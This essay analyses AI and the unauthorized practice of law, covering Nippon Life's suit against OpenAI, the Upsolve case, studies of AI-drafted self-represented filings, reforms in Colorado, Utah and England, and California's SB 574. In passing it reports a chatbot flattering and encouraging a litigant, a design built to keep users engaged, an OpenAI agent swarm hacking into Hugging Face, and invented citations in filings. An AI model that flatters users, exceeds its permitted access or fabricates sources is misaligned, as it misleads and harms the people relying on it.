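For decades after the American Revolution, many states let almost anyone represent another person in court. New Hampshire extended this right to every citizen over 21 in 1842, and Indiana's 1851 constitution extended it to every voter (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). Illinois was stricter. In 1841 its Supreme Court rejected a legal document signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, explaining that the licensing law protected clients from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

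In the late 1800s, legal work spread from courtrooms to contracts and other paperwork, and lawyers began to face competition from corporations. Illinois responded in 1917 by banning corporations from providing legal services to customers.

Later disputes were often about products and services that let people handle legal matters without a lawyer. Markovich (2026), in *When technology & regulation clash*, recounts how lawyers' associations used UPL lawsuits during the Great Depression to stop automobile clubs from giving their members legal help. In the 1960s lawyers tried to suppress *How to Avoid Probate!*, Norman Dacey's book on estate planning without a lawyer, but courts ruled that general information in a book was protected speech. The Texas bar won a case against legal software in the 1990s, but the state legislature then exempted such software from the UPL rules. LegalZoom, a website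 that automates legal documents, survived years of lawsuits and regulatory challenges.

Markovich, who heads a trade association for legal technology companies, thinks lawyers were mainly protecting their business. That may be true of the automobile clubs, but the Illinois decision of 1841 came before lawyers had corporate rivals. A chatbot also raises the old concern about bad advice more directly than Dacey's book did. The book gave every reader the same text, while ChatGPT allegedly assessed a letter from Dela Torre's lawyer for her.

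Both Illinois statutes are still in force. The Attorney Act, from the 1800s, bars any "person" from practicing law without a license, and the 1917 law covers corporations. Kalish considers the 1917 law the obvious fit for a company whose chatbot allegedly gives legal advice, but Nippon Life invoked only the Attorney Act. This makes it easier for OpenAI to argue, as Mealey's *OpenAI* (2026) reports, that ChatGPT is "not a person" and therefore cannot practice law. Nippon Life can answer that it sued two OpenAI companies, not the chatbot, and that statutes often count a company as a person.

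Nippon Life also has to show that it has standing to sue, which requires an injury of its own. In an earlier Illinois case, a law firm accused DoNotPay, which sold an AI service as "the world's first robot lawyer", of practicing law without a license. A court dismissed the case because the firm lacked standing, according to Hickey's *Access to Justice, AI, and the Unauthorized Practice of Law*. Nippon Life can at least cite its legal bills as an injury.

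### Whether ChatGPT gave legal advice

Illinois courts define the practice of law broadly. Under a 1933 decision cited in the complaint, this includes preparing court papers and giving "all advice to clients" on legal matters. If Nippon Life's account is accurate, ChatGPT applied a procedural rule to one woman's settlement and drafted her motion, which fits the usual definition of legal advice. Kalish thinks that if an unlicensed friend had done the same, it would be "an open-and-shut case", because the exemption for people who represent themselves does not cover their helpers.

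OpenAI responds that Dela Torre was doing her own legal work with a tool. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's position as saying the insurer should complain about people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions, not about the platform. Dela Torre did choose the goal, supply the facts and file the papers. But ChatGPT allegedly chose the rule and the arguments, which is what people usually pay a lawyer to do. A word processor doesn't make those choices, and a book of forms leaves the reader to work out which form applies.

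Kalish accuses OpenAI of wanting to "have its cake and eat it too" by praising ChatGPT's legal ability while denying that it gives advice. The company told the court that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that "advances access to justice", but a few paragraphs later described the model as predicting the most appropriate sequence of words.

The accusation of inconsistency is only partly fair, because OpenAI can consistently hold that ChatGPT is useful and that it isn't a lawyer. A law library advances access to justice without practicing law, and a third-year law student may write a better brief than some lawyers without being allowed to sell it. Kalish also attributes to OpenAI the claim that models can "do great work in legal fields", but the passages Kalish quotes make a more modest claim.

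The description of how ChatGPT works helps OpenAI much less. A model that predicts words can still produce a paragraph that identifies the rule a particular woman should use, and whether that paragraph is advice depends on its content and how she was likely to use it. OpenAI seems to recognize this in its own rules. According to Nippon Life, OpenAI changed its terms on October 29, 2025 to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. That prohibition would have little point if ChatGPT could not produce such advice. OpenAI's better argument is that the user is the one practicing law, an argument that works just as well if the output is excellent.

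### Whether software can know or intend

The insurer's other two claims require proof of more than legal advice. For tortious interference with a contract, the insurer must show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it without justification. The other claim is that OpenAI aided an abuse of process, which is the use of court procedures for an improper purpose such as harassment.

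The dates in the complaint are a problem for the first of these claims. Dela Torre told her lawyer on January 3, 2025 that she wanted to challenge the settlement, and she began using ChatGPT for legal help around January 7, so she had the goal before the chatbot encouraged it. Nippon Life can reply that wanting to break a contract is not the same as breaking it, and that she might not have acted without a finished motion to file.

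OpenAI argues that ChatGPT "does not and cannot have the requisite level of knowledge and intent". Nippon Life replies that OpenAI itself trained the model to behave as it did, and knew of Dela Torre's chats because it monitors users. But scanning conversations for harmful content doesn't mean that anyone at OpenAI knew about one disability settlement in Illinois.

Nippon Life cites *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) for the claim that an AI system's behavior can count as intentional. Nay led the 2023 tax experiment. The paper argues that intent in law has never been only a matter of what is in someone's mind. In a well-known contract case, a man said he had been joking when he signed an agreement to sell his farm, but the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had looked serious. Courts also convict corporations of crimes that require intent, although a corporation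 has no mind. Gervais and Nay conclude that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without making the system a legal person or deciding whether it is conscious.

In one of their experiments, they asked an AI agent to build a working web server with a login system, then sabotaged the job with missing software, blocked files and other faults. Over 50 trials, the agent almost never just repeated a failed command, and it never swapped the assigned goal for an easier one, even when it gave up. Courts often infer purpose from this kind of persistence in people. OpenAI responds that the question is whether the AI "desired" the outcome, and that persistence is not enough.

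Gervais and Nay have the better argument on this point, since a court can find intent in a corporation and so does not need to find that a chatbot has desires. But their paper helps Nippon Life less than it might seem, because the agent in the experiment stuck to a goal that a person had given it. If ChatGPT did the same for Dela Torre, that suggests it was carrying out her intention, not OpenAI's. The law firm Jones Walker quotes the paper's principle that "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target." Under that principle, the court would still have to decide which human or company to attribute the conduct to.

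Nippon Life has also cited OpenAI's report on how a swarm of its agents hacked into the company Hugging Face. OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" and wrote that they acted "knowing" certain facts. The insurer argues that this wording contradicts OpenAI's account of ChatGPT as a word predictor. The wording is awkward for OpenAI, but engineers often use such verbs as shorthand, and what agents did in 2026 is weak evidence about a chat in January 2025.

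Nippon Life could avoid most of these questions about intent by concentrating on how OpenAI designed ChatGPT. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* predicts that it will take this approach, which plaintiffs used successfully against Meta in March 2026. The complaint already alleges that OpenAI designed the chatbot to keep users engaged. A design that makes a chatbot too ready to agree with an angry client could do harm whether or not the software intends anything.

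OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026. The case was still pending on October 9, and no ruling seems to have been reported by early December. In deciding whether to dismiss, the judge generally has to assume the alleged facts are true, so even a decision to let the case continue would not establish what ChatGPT told Dela Torre.

### Free speech and the Upsolve case

UPL rules restrict what one person may tell another, so they may conflict with the First Amendment. In the most relevant recent case, the nonprofit Upsolve wanted to train volunteers without law licenses, including a pastor in the South Bronx, to advise low-income New Yorkers whose creditors had sued them. The volunteers would help them fill out a one-page answer form supplied by the state. According to an opinion excerpted by Reason, the volunteers would give only spoken advice outside court, and could not file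 papers or handle clients' money.

Upsolve sued New York's attorney general in January 2022 to stop the state from enforcing its UPL rules against the program. Judge Paul Crotty granted an injunction that May in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James*. He held that the advice was protected speech and applied strict scrutiny, which requires a restriction to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. He also thought the program would help with an "avalanche" of unanswered debt cases.

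An appeals court reversed this decision in September 2025. Keckley (2025) reports in *2nd Circ. Allows NY AG To Curb Nonprofit's Debtor Coaching* that the judges agreed that the rules regulate speech but found them "content neutral". According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026), the judges thought the rules depend on the purpose and circumstances of the advice, not on any viewpoint. The lower court therefore had to use intermediate scrutiny, a more lenient test under which a rule must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

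On March 5, 2026, Judge Lewis Kaplan applied that test and dismissed Upsolve's suit. Bloomberg Law's *New York Defeats Debt Counseling Group's Free Speech Lawsuit* (2026) reports his finding that the state has a substantial interest in protecting the public from incompetent or unethical representation, and that its rules are narrowly tailored. On March 30, the US Supreme Court declined to review the appeals court's decision, which does not mean it agreed with that decision. In June, Berry and Greenberg (2026) again argued in *Upsolve v. James*, a brief for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the First Amendment protects such advice.

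If New York may stop a trained volunteer from talking someone through a one-page form for free, it can probably stop a company from selling software that gives tailored advice on any legal subject. But the appeals court's decision does not bind courts in Illinois. The protection for general information presumably still applies, so a chatbot could explain what Rule 60(b) allows, but it would create legal risk by telling a user how the rule applies to her own settlement.

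States can allow more legal help from nonlawyers than the First Amendment requires. In 2024 South Carolina's highest court approved a three-year pilot program in which the NAACP, a civil rights group, trains volunteers to advise tenants facing eviction. Hickey notes that lawyers supervise these volunteers but not Upsolve's. States can also allow software to provide legal help, as the reforms in Colorado and Utah try to do.

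A broad victory for Nippon Life could lead AI companies to stop their models from applying the law to anyone's situation in Illinois, including that of a tenant with a good defense against eviction. If OpenAI won because only a person can practice law, the Attorney Act would not protect people from even the worst legal software. Consumer protection law would still apply, and the Federal Trade Commission has already used it against DoNotPay, which in 2024 settled a case over deceptive claims about its AI. The judge could also rule more narrowly, for example by finding that Dela Torre had made up her mind before she consulted ChatGPT. Courts can already limit repeated filings by ordering an abusive litigant to get permission before filing anything more.

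### How many people without lawyers use AI

Few litigants file close to 88 documents, but a growing number of people seem to use AI to write to courts. Kalish cites two studies as finding AI-flagged writing in over 18% of self-represented filings. Shah and Levy (2026) report a figure of 18% in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, but it is a share of all the complaints they sampled, including those written by lawyers.

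Shah and Levy randomly selected 200 federal civil complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged 1.0% of the complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, nearly all of which were written before ChatGPT existed. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, so false positives can explain very little of the increase. Sampling error matters more, because the 2026 figure represents 36 complaints and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 24%.

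Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the published benchmark for Pangram did not include legal text, and that AI detectors have wrongly flagged writing by non-native English speakers. The 800 older complaints largely answer the first objection with respect to false positives. They answer the second less well, because lawyers' complaints are overrepresented in the archive and the detector may make more mistakes with other writers. Pangram may also miss AI text that someone has reworded. Shah and Levy think the 18% is, if anything, too low, since people without lawyers probably use AI more than lawyers do.

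*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) produced a lower figure for self-represented complaints alone. It examined 12,842 of them from two large categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. It used three features of the text that previous research had associated with AI, rather than a commercial detector, and set its threshold using complaints from before ChatGPT. After subtracting the share flagged in that earlier period, it estimated that 13.9% of the later complaints showed signs of AI. The estimate covers late 2022 to 2025, so it should be lower than a figure for 2026 alone. It also leaves out complaints written on standard court forms, where AI is harder to detect.

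Self-representation has become more common. Cohen-Sasson found that, excluding prisoners' petitions, plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.3% of federal civil cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.9% afterwards. By the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year, the share was 22.3%. Shah and Levy found the growth concentrated in simpler cases, such as consumer credit disputes, and absent from areas such as patents, as one would expect if AI had made complaints easier to write.

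An economic downturn could produce a similar pattern. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that self-represented filings also rose during the Great Recession, before these tools existed. He added that nobody has been able to show whether AI leads people to bring lawsuits they would not otherwise have brought. Shah and Levy acknowledge that they have not proved that AI caused the increase.

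There is little sign that AI helps people win. In Cohen-Sasson's data, courts dismissed 61.1% of the AI-flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. People with weak cases may be more likely to turn to AI, so the difference doesn't show that AI made their cases worse. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI has removed two filters. Writing a complaint used to take enough work to put people off, and a lawyer might have warned them that they would lose. A chatbot tends to agree with its user, as it clearly did in the gaslighting exchange if Nippon Life's account is accurate.

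But the AI-flagged complaints were also more likely to come from people who had not appeared earlier in the sample, so habitual litigants like the one Nippon Life describes do not explain most of them. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, told Law360 that he had contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organizations before using AI to sue four universities that had rejected his son, alleging racial discrimination. None would take the cases, and he has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of them. Without AI, he probably would not have sued. Dela Torre, by contrast, already had a lawyer, and the judge later agreed with that lawyer.

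## Opening legal services to AI in Colorado, Utah and England

Few people with a legal problem contact about 80 lawyers, as Nan Zhong did, and many contact none. Reformers want AI tools to be able to help these people without breaking the rules on the unauthorized practice of law (UPL). Colorado's regulator has said it will not usually prosecute over certain tools, a committee in Utah has proposed exempting such tools from the rules, and England has licensed a law firm that provides its services through AI.

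### How many people go without legal help

According to the National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025), 66% of Americans faced at least one legal problem over a four-year period, and they resolved only 49% of those problems. Among low-income households, 74% had a legal problem and most did not seek legal help. These figures come from surveys in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In debt collection, courts enter default judgments in as many as 95% of cases, usually because the person sued never responded.

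*Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026) counts over 100 million Americans in a "missing middle" who earn too much to qualify for free legal aid and too little to pay a lawyer. The definition includes households earning up to twice the median income, which is more than $160,000 a year, so some of these people could probably afford a lawyer for a serious problem. Volunteers can't fill the gap, because giving every household with a legal need even some help would require each American lawyer to raise their unpaid work from about 30 hours a year to over 900.

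The National Center wrote its paper with the Thomson Reuters Institute, whose parent company sells legal research and AI software, mainly to lawyers, and so gains if legal AI spreads. The paper offers states three options:

- A state could exempt AI legal tools from UPL rules if their providers register every year, disclose that no attorney provides the service, test its accuracy, protect users' data and let users report errors. Providers could not limit their liability to users.
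- A state could open a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which approved providers may offer services that the ordinary rules forbid.
- A state could punish only people who pretend to be lawyers, roughly as Alaska does. Anyone else could give advice and draft documents outside court, and the state would rely on lawsuits, consumer protection law and providers' reputations to deter bad work.

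The proposed exemption leaves out general-purpose models such as ChatGPT unless their makers market them as legal tools. OpenAI would have none of the new duties but also get no protection from the old rules. This is a large omission because people increasingly take legal problems to these models.

### Colorado's policy of not prosecuting

In January 2024, a state commission asked the Colorado Supreme Court to consider revising its rules on the unauthorized practice of law for new technology. A subcommittee first tried to write an exemption but had trouble finding one that would both encourage useful tools and protect their users. It then turned to a policy on prosecution, which the court's Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel adopted in September 2025 as a three-year pilot. Bednarz, who was part of the Colorado working group, and her colleagues call it the first general policy of its kind.

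*Workgroup Meeting* (2026), a set of papers from the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform for a September 2 meeting, summarizes the policy's terms. The policy covers nonlawyers who provide legal help, particularly technology platforms. Providers must have a lawyer supervise the service or use some other check on quality. They must also make clear that they are not licensed lawyers, explain how they handle private information, and have users acknowledge the service's limits. Providers can still be prosecuted if they deceive or harm people.

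The policy excludes matters involving incarceration, juvenile detention, safety or custodial decisions. It could cover a tool that helps a tenant recover a deposit, but not one that helps someone get a court order against a violent partner. A general chatbot answers both kinds of question, so its maker would find it hard to stay within the policy.

Even a tool that meets every condition gets limited protection. Bednarz and colleagues stress that the underlying law has not changed, that a provider cannot use the policy as a defense in a civil suit, and that it does not bind other enforcement bodies or the office's next head. The regulator can also withdraw the policy without going through the legislature. The ABA Journal overstated the policy when it wrote that lawyers in Colorado were "saying no" to the idea that using AI for legal help is UPL. The Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel's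 *Understanding Unauthorized Practice of Law ("UPL") Issues* (2026) still warns consumers that companies offering these services "could be engaged in the unauthorized practice of law".

The policy may also miss organizations' main concerns. In March 2026, Ransom Wydner, formerly of the legal software company SixFifty, spoke to the Utah committee's working group on AI. According to minutes in the committee's April papers, *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), the discussion suggested that many organizations worry less about regulators than about private lawsuits, insurance and their reputation. Colorado's policy does little about any of these. Its main advantage is that the office could adopt it without a rule change and can revise it as the technology changes.

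### What Utah's sandbox found

Utah's Supreme Court opened its sandbox in August 2020, over two years before ChatGPT appeared. The court hoped companies would build services that needed little or no help from lawyers, perhaps even an "AI lawyer". The sandbox authorized only one such provider, which never launched and later withdrew. It also authorized three companies that combined lawyers with software, including Rasa Legal, which helps people clear their criminal records and has since left the sandbox. The National Center reports that no participant used advanced generative AI to provide services.

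In its draft report, the working group mostly blames timing. It says AI became good enough for complex legal tasks around 2025 and then reached consumers directly, without anyone applying to the sandbox. Changing rules also discouraged investors. The staff, two full-time employees and a volunteer board that met monthly, was too small and had no technology experts. Utah's separate Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has five people to oversee three companies.

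The draft report describes the number of complaints about companies that combined lawyers with software as "very low" relative to the services they provided, but gives no figures. The working group draws no strong conclusion from this because the early data collection was poor and no similar system records complaints about ordinary lawyers, so there is nothing to compare the rate with.

Customers can also complain only about mistakes they notice. If software leaves a necessary clause out of a will, the person who made the will may never find out. The sandbox is therefore weak evidence that AI legal advice is safe, because complaints miss some harm and the sandbox tested hardly any AI advice.

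### Utah's proposed exemption

The court then asked the working group to recommend which legal technology should count as practicing law. Utah's current rule defines practicing law as helping another person by applying legal principles to that person's "facts and circumstances". Taken literally, a definition this broad can cover even popular tax software.

In April 2026 the group considered a draft that would let an "electronic nonlawyer" fill in forms and draft documents from a user's information. It could not give specific advice, which included "synthesizing a person's facts and recommending a particular legal action". Drafting and advice are hard to separate in practice. Software that drafts a tenant's answer to an eviction suit has to choose which defenses to include, and that choice amounts to a recommendation.

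The August 26 draft drops the distinction. It would permit legal services through "technology-based tools", including AI, as long as users see three conspicuous warnings: that the tool is not an attorney and does not provide the same advice or service as one, that what users tell it is not confidential and could be used in litigation, and that it can make mistakes and is no substitute for a licensed lawyer. The group declined to sort legal technology by activity because it thought any such list would soon be out of date.

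The group also chose a court rule because it goes through public comment and gives companies more certainty, although a standing order would have been easier to amend. Utah lets people harmed by the unauthorized practice of law sue, so an exemption in the rule should protect a provider from both those suits and prosecution, which Colorado's policy can't do.

One model for the proposal is a Texas law that exempts software carrying a clear notice that it is not a substitute for an attorney's advice. Texas passed the law after the dispute over legal software in the 1990s, when a program could produce only what its developers had put into it, though the working group calls the law recent. New York's legislature, by contrast, is considering a ban on legal advice from chatbots, which could shut down existing tools that help tenants get repairs or recover deposits.

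Warnings are easy to provide and check, but they may not correct the most important misunderstanding. The discussion with Wydner suggested that people rarely mistake an AI tool for an attorney, and more often don't know when they need legal advice. A tenant who reads that the tool "can make mistakes" still can't tell whether it has missed a deadline in her case. The August draft leaves open whether Utah should also require a lawyer's involvement, as Colorado sometimes does.

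### England's AI law firm

In England and Wales, anyone may give legal advice. The law reserves only certain activities for authorized professionals, such as conducting a court case for someone else. A chatbot therefore needs no license to explain how to recover a debt, but a business needs one to handle the court claim.

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced that it had authorized Garfield.Law, a firm that helps businesses recover unpaid debts. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how it works. An unpaid plumber, for example, uploads the invoice and any contract. The software checks whether it is too late to sue and whether the customer is solvent, then drafts a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before legal action for £7.50. If the customer disputes the debt, the software drafts a reply. It can then issue a claim for up to £10,000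 in the small claims court and prepare the documents for trial.

The plumber has to approve each step. According to the SRA, the software cannot propose relevant case law, because of the high risk that it would invent cases. The regulator also checked how the firm would review its work, keep information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest, in a process that took eight months.

Calling the firm "AI-only" is slightly misleading, because it has a team of about 15 people, including four solicitors and a barrister. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance. Its co-founder Philip Young, an experienced litigator, planned to check every document at first and later only a sample chosen by risk.

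How well sampling works depends on how common serious errors are. If six of 600 claims contained a serious error, a random 10% sample would miss all six about half the time. Checking the riskiest claims instead should catch more, if Young can predict which those are.

Garfield's first contested trial was a modest success. Bar and Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial* reports that the consultant spent about £400 in AI fees and won the full £7,000 she claimed, against a defendant with solicitors and a barrister. But Garfield also hired a barrister to speak and question witnesses at the hearing. The firm says it had processed over 600 claims and helped recover nearly £500,000, roughly £800 a claim. Few lawyers would find debts of that size worth pursuing.

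However, this is access to justice for creditors. The American figures on default judgments are about defendants, who often have no help. Law firms told Young they could use Garfield to pursue more small debts without hiring staff. He argues that defendants benefit too, because they receive properly presented claims. That may be true of defendants who would have been sued anyway, but cheaper claims could also mean more people are sued.

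Other English firms divide the work between software and people differently. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) describes Lawfairy, which assesses immigration cases for £149 using fixed rules that people wrote in advance. Generative AI helps with the interface but does not decide the legal conclusions. Its first successful client had been about to apply for the wrong type of visa, and a solicitor then found further problems and completed the application. *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (Legal Futures, 2026) covers the November launch of Conclusive Legal, an AI-powered but "human first" firm that offers litigation at fixed prices.

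When a regulator licenses a firm, it can question, discipline or close that firm. If Garfield sends a claim to the wrong address, its solicitors are responsible for the mistake. Utah's proposal would instead exempt the tool, and the provider would not have to register or name a responsible person. Exemption lets many more tools reach the public, including free ones from small nonprofits that could not spend eight months seeking a regulator's approval. But if something goes wrong, the user has to find out who is responsible.

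### Consumer law and DoNotPay

A state could punish companies that mislead or harm their customers instead of deciding whether their software practices law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, took this approach with DoNotPay. In September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had advertised its "robot lawyer" without testing whether the output was as good as a human lawyer's, and without employing any attorneys. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and to stop claiming that its service could replace a professional unless it had evidence.

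The FTC did not need to define legal advice or show that it had been injured itself to bring this case. A law firm had sued DoNotPay for the unauthorized practice of law, but its suit failed because it could not show an injury of its own. The FTC's remedy also fitted the problem, since DoNotPay could keep selling its software as long as it described the product honestly.

But the case was about advertising. A company that gives terrible advice is harder to accuse of deception if it promised little, and Utah's three warnings might make it harder still, because the provider could point out that it had conspicuously told the user not to rely on the tool. The August draft preserves users' other legal remedies, but those help only if a court would still find the provider at fault.

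Consumer law also depends on someone bringing a case. In Colorado this would be the attorney general or the injured person, because the office that wrote the policy on AI tools does not enforce consumer protection statutes, according to the Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel's *OARC Update May 2026* (2026). Utah's working group doubts that people who couldn't afford a lawyer could afford to sue a software company. Many AI tools also require users to waive the right to damages. Lucian Pera, an expert on legal ethics, told the group that these waivers may violate state consumer law. North Carolina already forbids them for websites that generate legal documents, and the National Center would extend the ban to AI legal tools.

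### Objections and replies

People often discover that legal advice was bad only when it is too late to correct. A tenant may miss the deadline to answer an eviction suit because a chatbot miscounted the days, and lose her home before she learns of the error. Reformers reply that the fair comparison is with the help people get now, which is often none. That argument is persuasive for a debtor who would otherwise have ignored the lawsuit and lost by default, but much less so for someone who gives up a good settlement or skips a free legal aid clinic because the chatbot's answer sounded certain.

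Testing tools before release would prevent some of this harm. Bednarz and colleagues describe a family law chatbot that was too unreliable to deploy because it had no access to the facts of users' cases and was only 60% accurate. A company could have released it anyway under a rule that required only warnings.

People who ask an AI for legal help may have less confidentiality than a lawyer's clients. Attorney-client privilege generally keeps an opponent from seeing what a client tells a lawyer. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal court in New York held that this privilege does not cover conversations with Claude because Claude is not an attorney. Other courts have protected some AI chats as "work product", the material that people prepare for a lawsuit. A federal court in Michigan refused to make a plaintiff hand over her exchanges with ChatGPT, reasoning that they reflected her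 own thinking. The law is unsettled, and work product protection may not cover what someone typed before expecting a lawsuit.

Utah's answer is to warn people, which is honest, but a user who takes the warning seriously may leave out embarrassing facts and so get worse advice. A licensed firm such as Garfield at least has a professional duty to keep its clients' information confidential. But according to the Law Gazette, the SRA thinks lawyers who share case details with public chatbots like ChatGPT will probably breach client confidentiality and may permanently give up privilege.

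The three jurisdictions' approaches differ more clearly on insurance. English law firms must have it, but Utah's draft exemption doesn't require it, and the committee's summary of Colorado's conditions lists no such requirement. Reformers can point out that injured users keep the right to sue for negligence, but those users may recover nothing from a startup with no insurance and little money. A state could require insurance without requiring a law license, though the premiums might drive out the free tools that poor tenants use.

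Some researchers fear a two-tier system, with good tools for people who can pay and unreliable ones for everyone else. Bednarz and colleagues take this seriously and want states to keep funding legal aid and court-run tools alongside any reform. They also point out that people who can't get a specialized tool are already using general chatbots, so a strict ban on specialized tools could leave poorer users with the worse option. This argument holds only if the specialized tools are better. Many have not been rigorously studied, and the National Center complains that a "disappointing number" launched with little evidence of testing.

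### How the models compare

| | Colorado's policy | Utah's sandbox | Utah's August 2026 draft | Licensed firm in England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | No approval in advance | Application and vetting | Three warnings to users | Review by the SRA, which took eight months for Garfield |
| Quality | Lawyer supervision or another quality check | Audits and regular reports | No check required so far | Solicitors responsible for all output |
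| Redress | Civil suits and consumer law | Complaints to the sandbox, which could suspend a provider | Civil suits and consumer law | Insured firm and a professional regulator |
| Evidence of harm | Little so far | Few complaints, but hardly any AI advice tested | Not yet in use | The firm's own figures on claims and recoveries |

England's model is the safest for individual clients, but Garfield's roughly 600 claims are few compared with the unmet need, and the firm handles only one kind of dispute. Utah's draft could reach far more people, but it gives much less assurance that the help is good. Colorado's condition of a quality check is a reasonable compromise, though nobody has to show in advance that the check works.

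Regulators could collect better evidence without much difficulty. They could take a random sample of finished cases, have experienced lawyers look for serious mistakes, and follow up on what happened to the users. The SRA is well placed to do this because it can ask a licensed firm for its files. Colorado could make the same access a condition of not prosecuting. Ideally, the reviewers would also check a sample of human lawyers' cases, without knowing which were which, because a tool that makes a serious mistake in one case in fifty may be better or worse than a local solicitor.

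## California's limits on lawyers' use of AI

While Colorado and Utah have been deciding how much legal work software may do without a lawyer, California has limited how much of that work lawyers may hand to generative AI, meaning systems such as language models that produce text, images or other content. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 574 on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*). Its most disputed sentence is "An attorney shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence." The law defines neither "delegate" nor "practice of law".

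### How the bill changed

According to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), which collects the bill's versions and official analyses, the bill began in 2025 as a trivial edit to a law about the University of California and then became a housing bill. In January 2026 its author, State Senator Thomas Umberg, replaced its contents with rules on AI.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, *SB 574* (2026), traces the rules to two sources. One was a state standard on judges' use of AI, which covers confidentiality and accuracy. The other was *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 case in which an appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for filing a brief full of quotations that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer said he had not known that AI often makes up sources. The court wrote that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible attorney "has not personally read and verified",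 and Umberg copied this into the bill almost word for word.

According to ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification*, an Assembly committee added the ban on delegation in July, along with a duty to tell courts about AI use. In August another committee deleted the words "read and" from the citation rule and removed a duty to take out biased content. Both houses passed the bill on August 31 with no votes against it. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), keeps the sentence on delegation exactly as critics had quoted it in August.

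### Duties on lawyers and arbitrators

A lawyer who uses generative AI "to assist in the practice of law" may not enter confidential information into a system unless access is restricted to her and people she authorizes, who must keep it confidential. This probably rules out some consumer chatbots. She must take reasonable steps to check the AI's output and correct its errors. The law firm Holland & Knight, which Carolino quotes, thinks checking a citation may mean confirming that the authority exists, is still good law and supports the point. She must also disclose her use of generative AI to the court for every document she submits.

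A separate rule requires an attorney responsible for a court filing to have "personally verified" each citation in it, whether or not AI supplied the citation. The rule does not specify what verifying involves. If it includes confirming that a case supports the point it is cited for, the attorney would have to read at least part of the case. Deleting "read and" from the text may therefore change little.

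Judges may not learn much from the disclosures. The law covers any system that "can generate" content, which likely includes AI features inside legal research platforms, according to an Assembly analysis in the CalMatters collection. Most filings could therefore carry the same notice, whether the lawyer ran one search or had a model write the whole brief.

Judges have no matching duty. A June version of the bill would have required them to disclose whether anyone had relied on AI in researching or drafting a ruling. The final law only requires the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to revisit its standard for judges. Los Angeles County's main trial court is testing an AI clerk, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026).

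Arbitrators, whom the parties to a dispute use in place of a judge, face a stricter rule. They may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. They also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the case record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment.

The American Arbitration Association already offers an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone, if both sides agree to use it. The software evaluates the claims and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews and may revise. An arbitrator who approves such a draft still makes the final decision, but has arguably delegated part of the process because the software weighed the claims first. The law doesn't specify whether this counts as delegation, or what happens to a decision if the arbitrator broke the rule. The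 association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, partly because of the AI provisions and partly because of a separate section on the confidentiality of mediation.

### How courts and the State Bar can enforce it

The citation rule has the clearest penalties because legislators put it in an existing section on court filings. An opponent can ask for sanctions, but the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. After that, the judge can fine the lawyer or make them pay some of the opponent's legal costs, but the penalty can't exceed what is needed to deter a repetition. The section excludes discovery, when the parties exchange evidence, so an invented case in a discovery motion would not break this rule. The rule also applies only to attorneys, so a self-represented litigant who cites an invented case is subject only to the older, more general duties.

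The bill also seems to contain a cross-referencing mistake, which ComplexDiscovery pointed out before the vote. The section on filings has long protected clients from fines for violating its paragraph (2), which used to forbid legal arguments with no basis in law. SB 574 made the citation rule the new paragraph (2) and moved the older rule into paragraph (1), but left the reference unchanged. Read literally, the law now protects clients from fines for their lawyers' unverified citations, but no longer for their lawyers' baseless arguments.

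The ban on delegation and the duties on confidentiality and disclosure have no penalties of their own. They are part of the State Bar Act, so the State Bar, which licenses and disciplines California's lawyers, will presumably enforce them. It can already discipline lawyers over AI use without the new law. In April 2026 it brought disciplinary charges against two attorneys over false AI-generated content in court filings, and a third agreed to a license suspension.

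### Three cases

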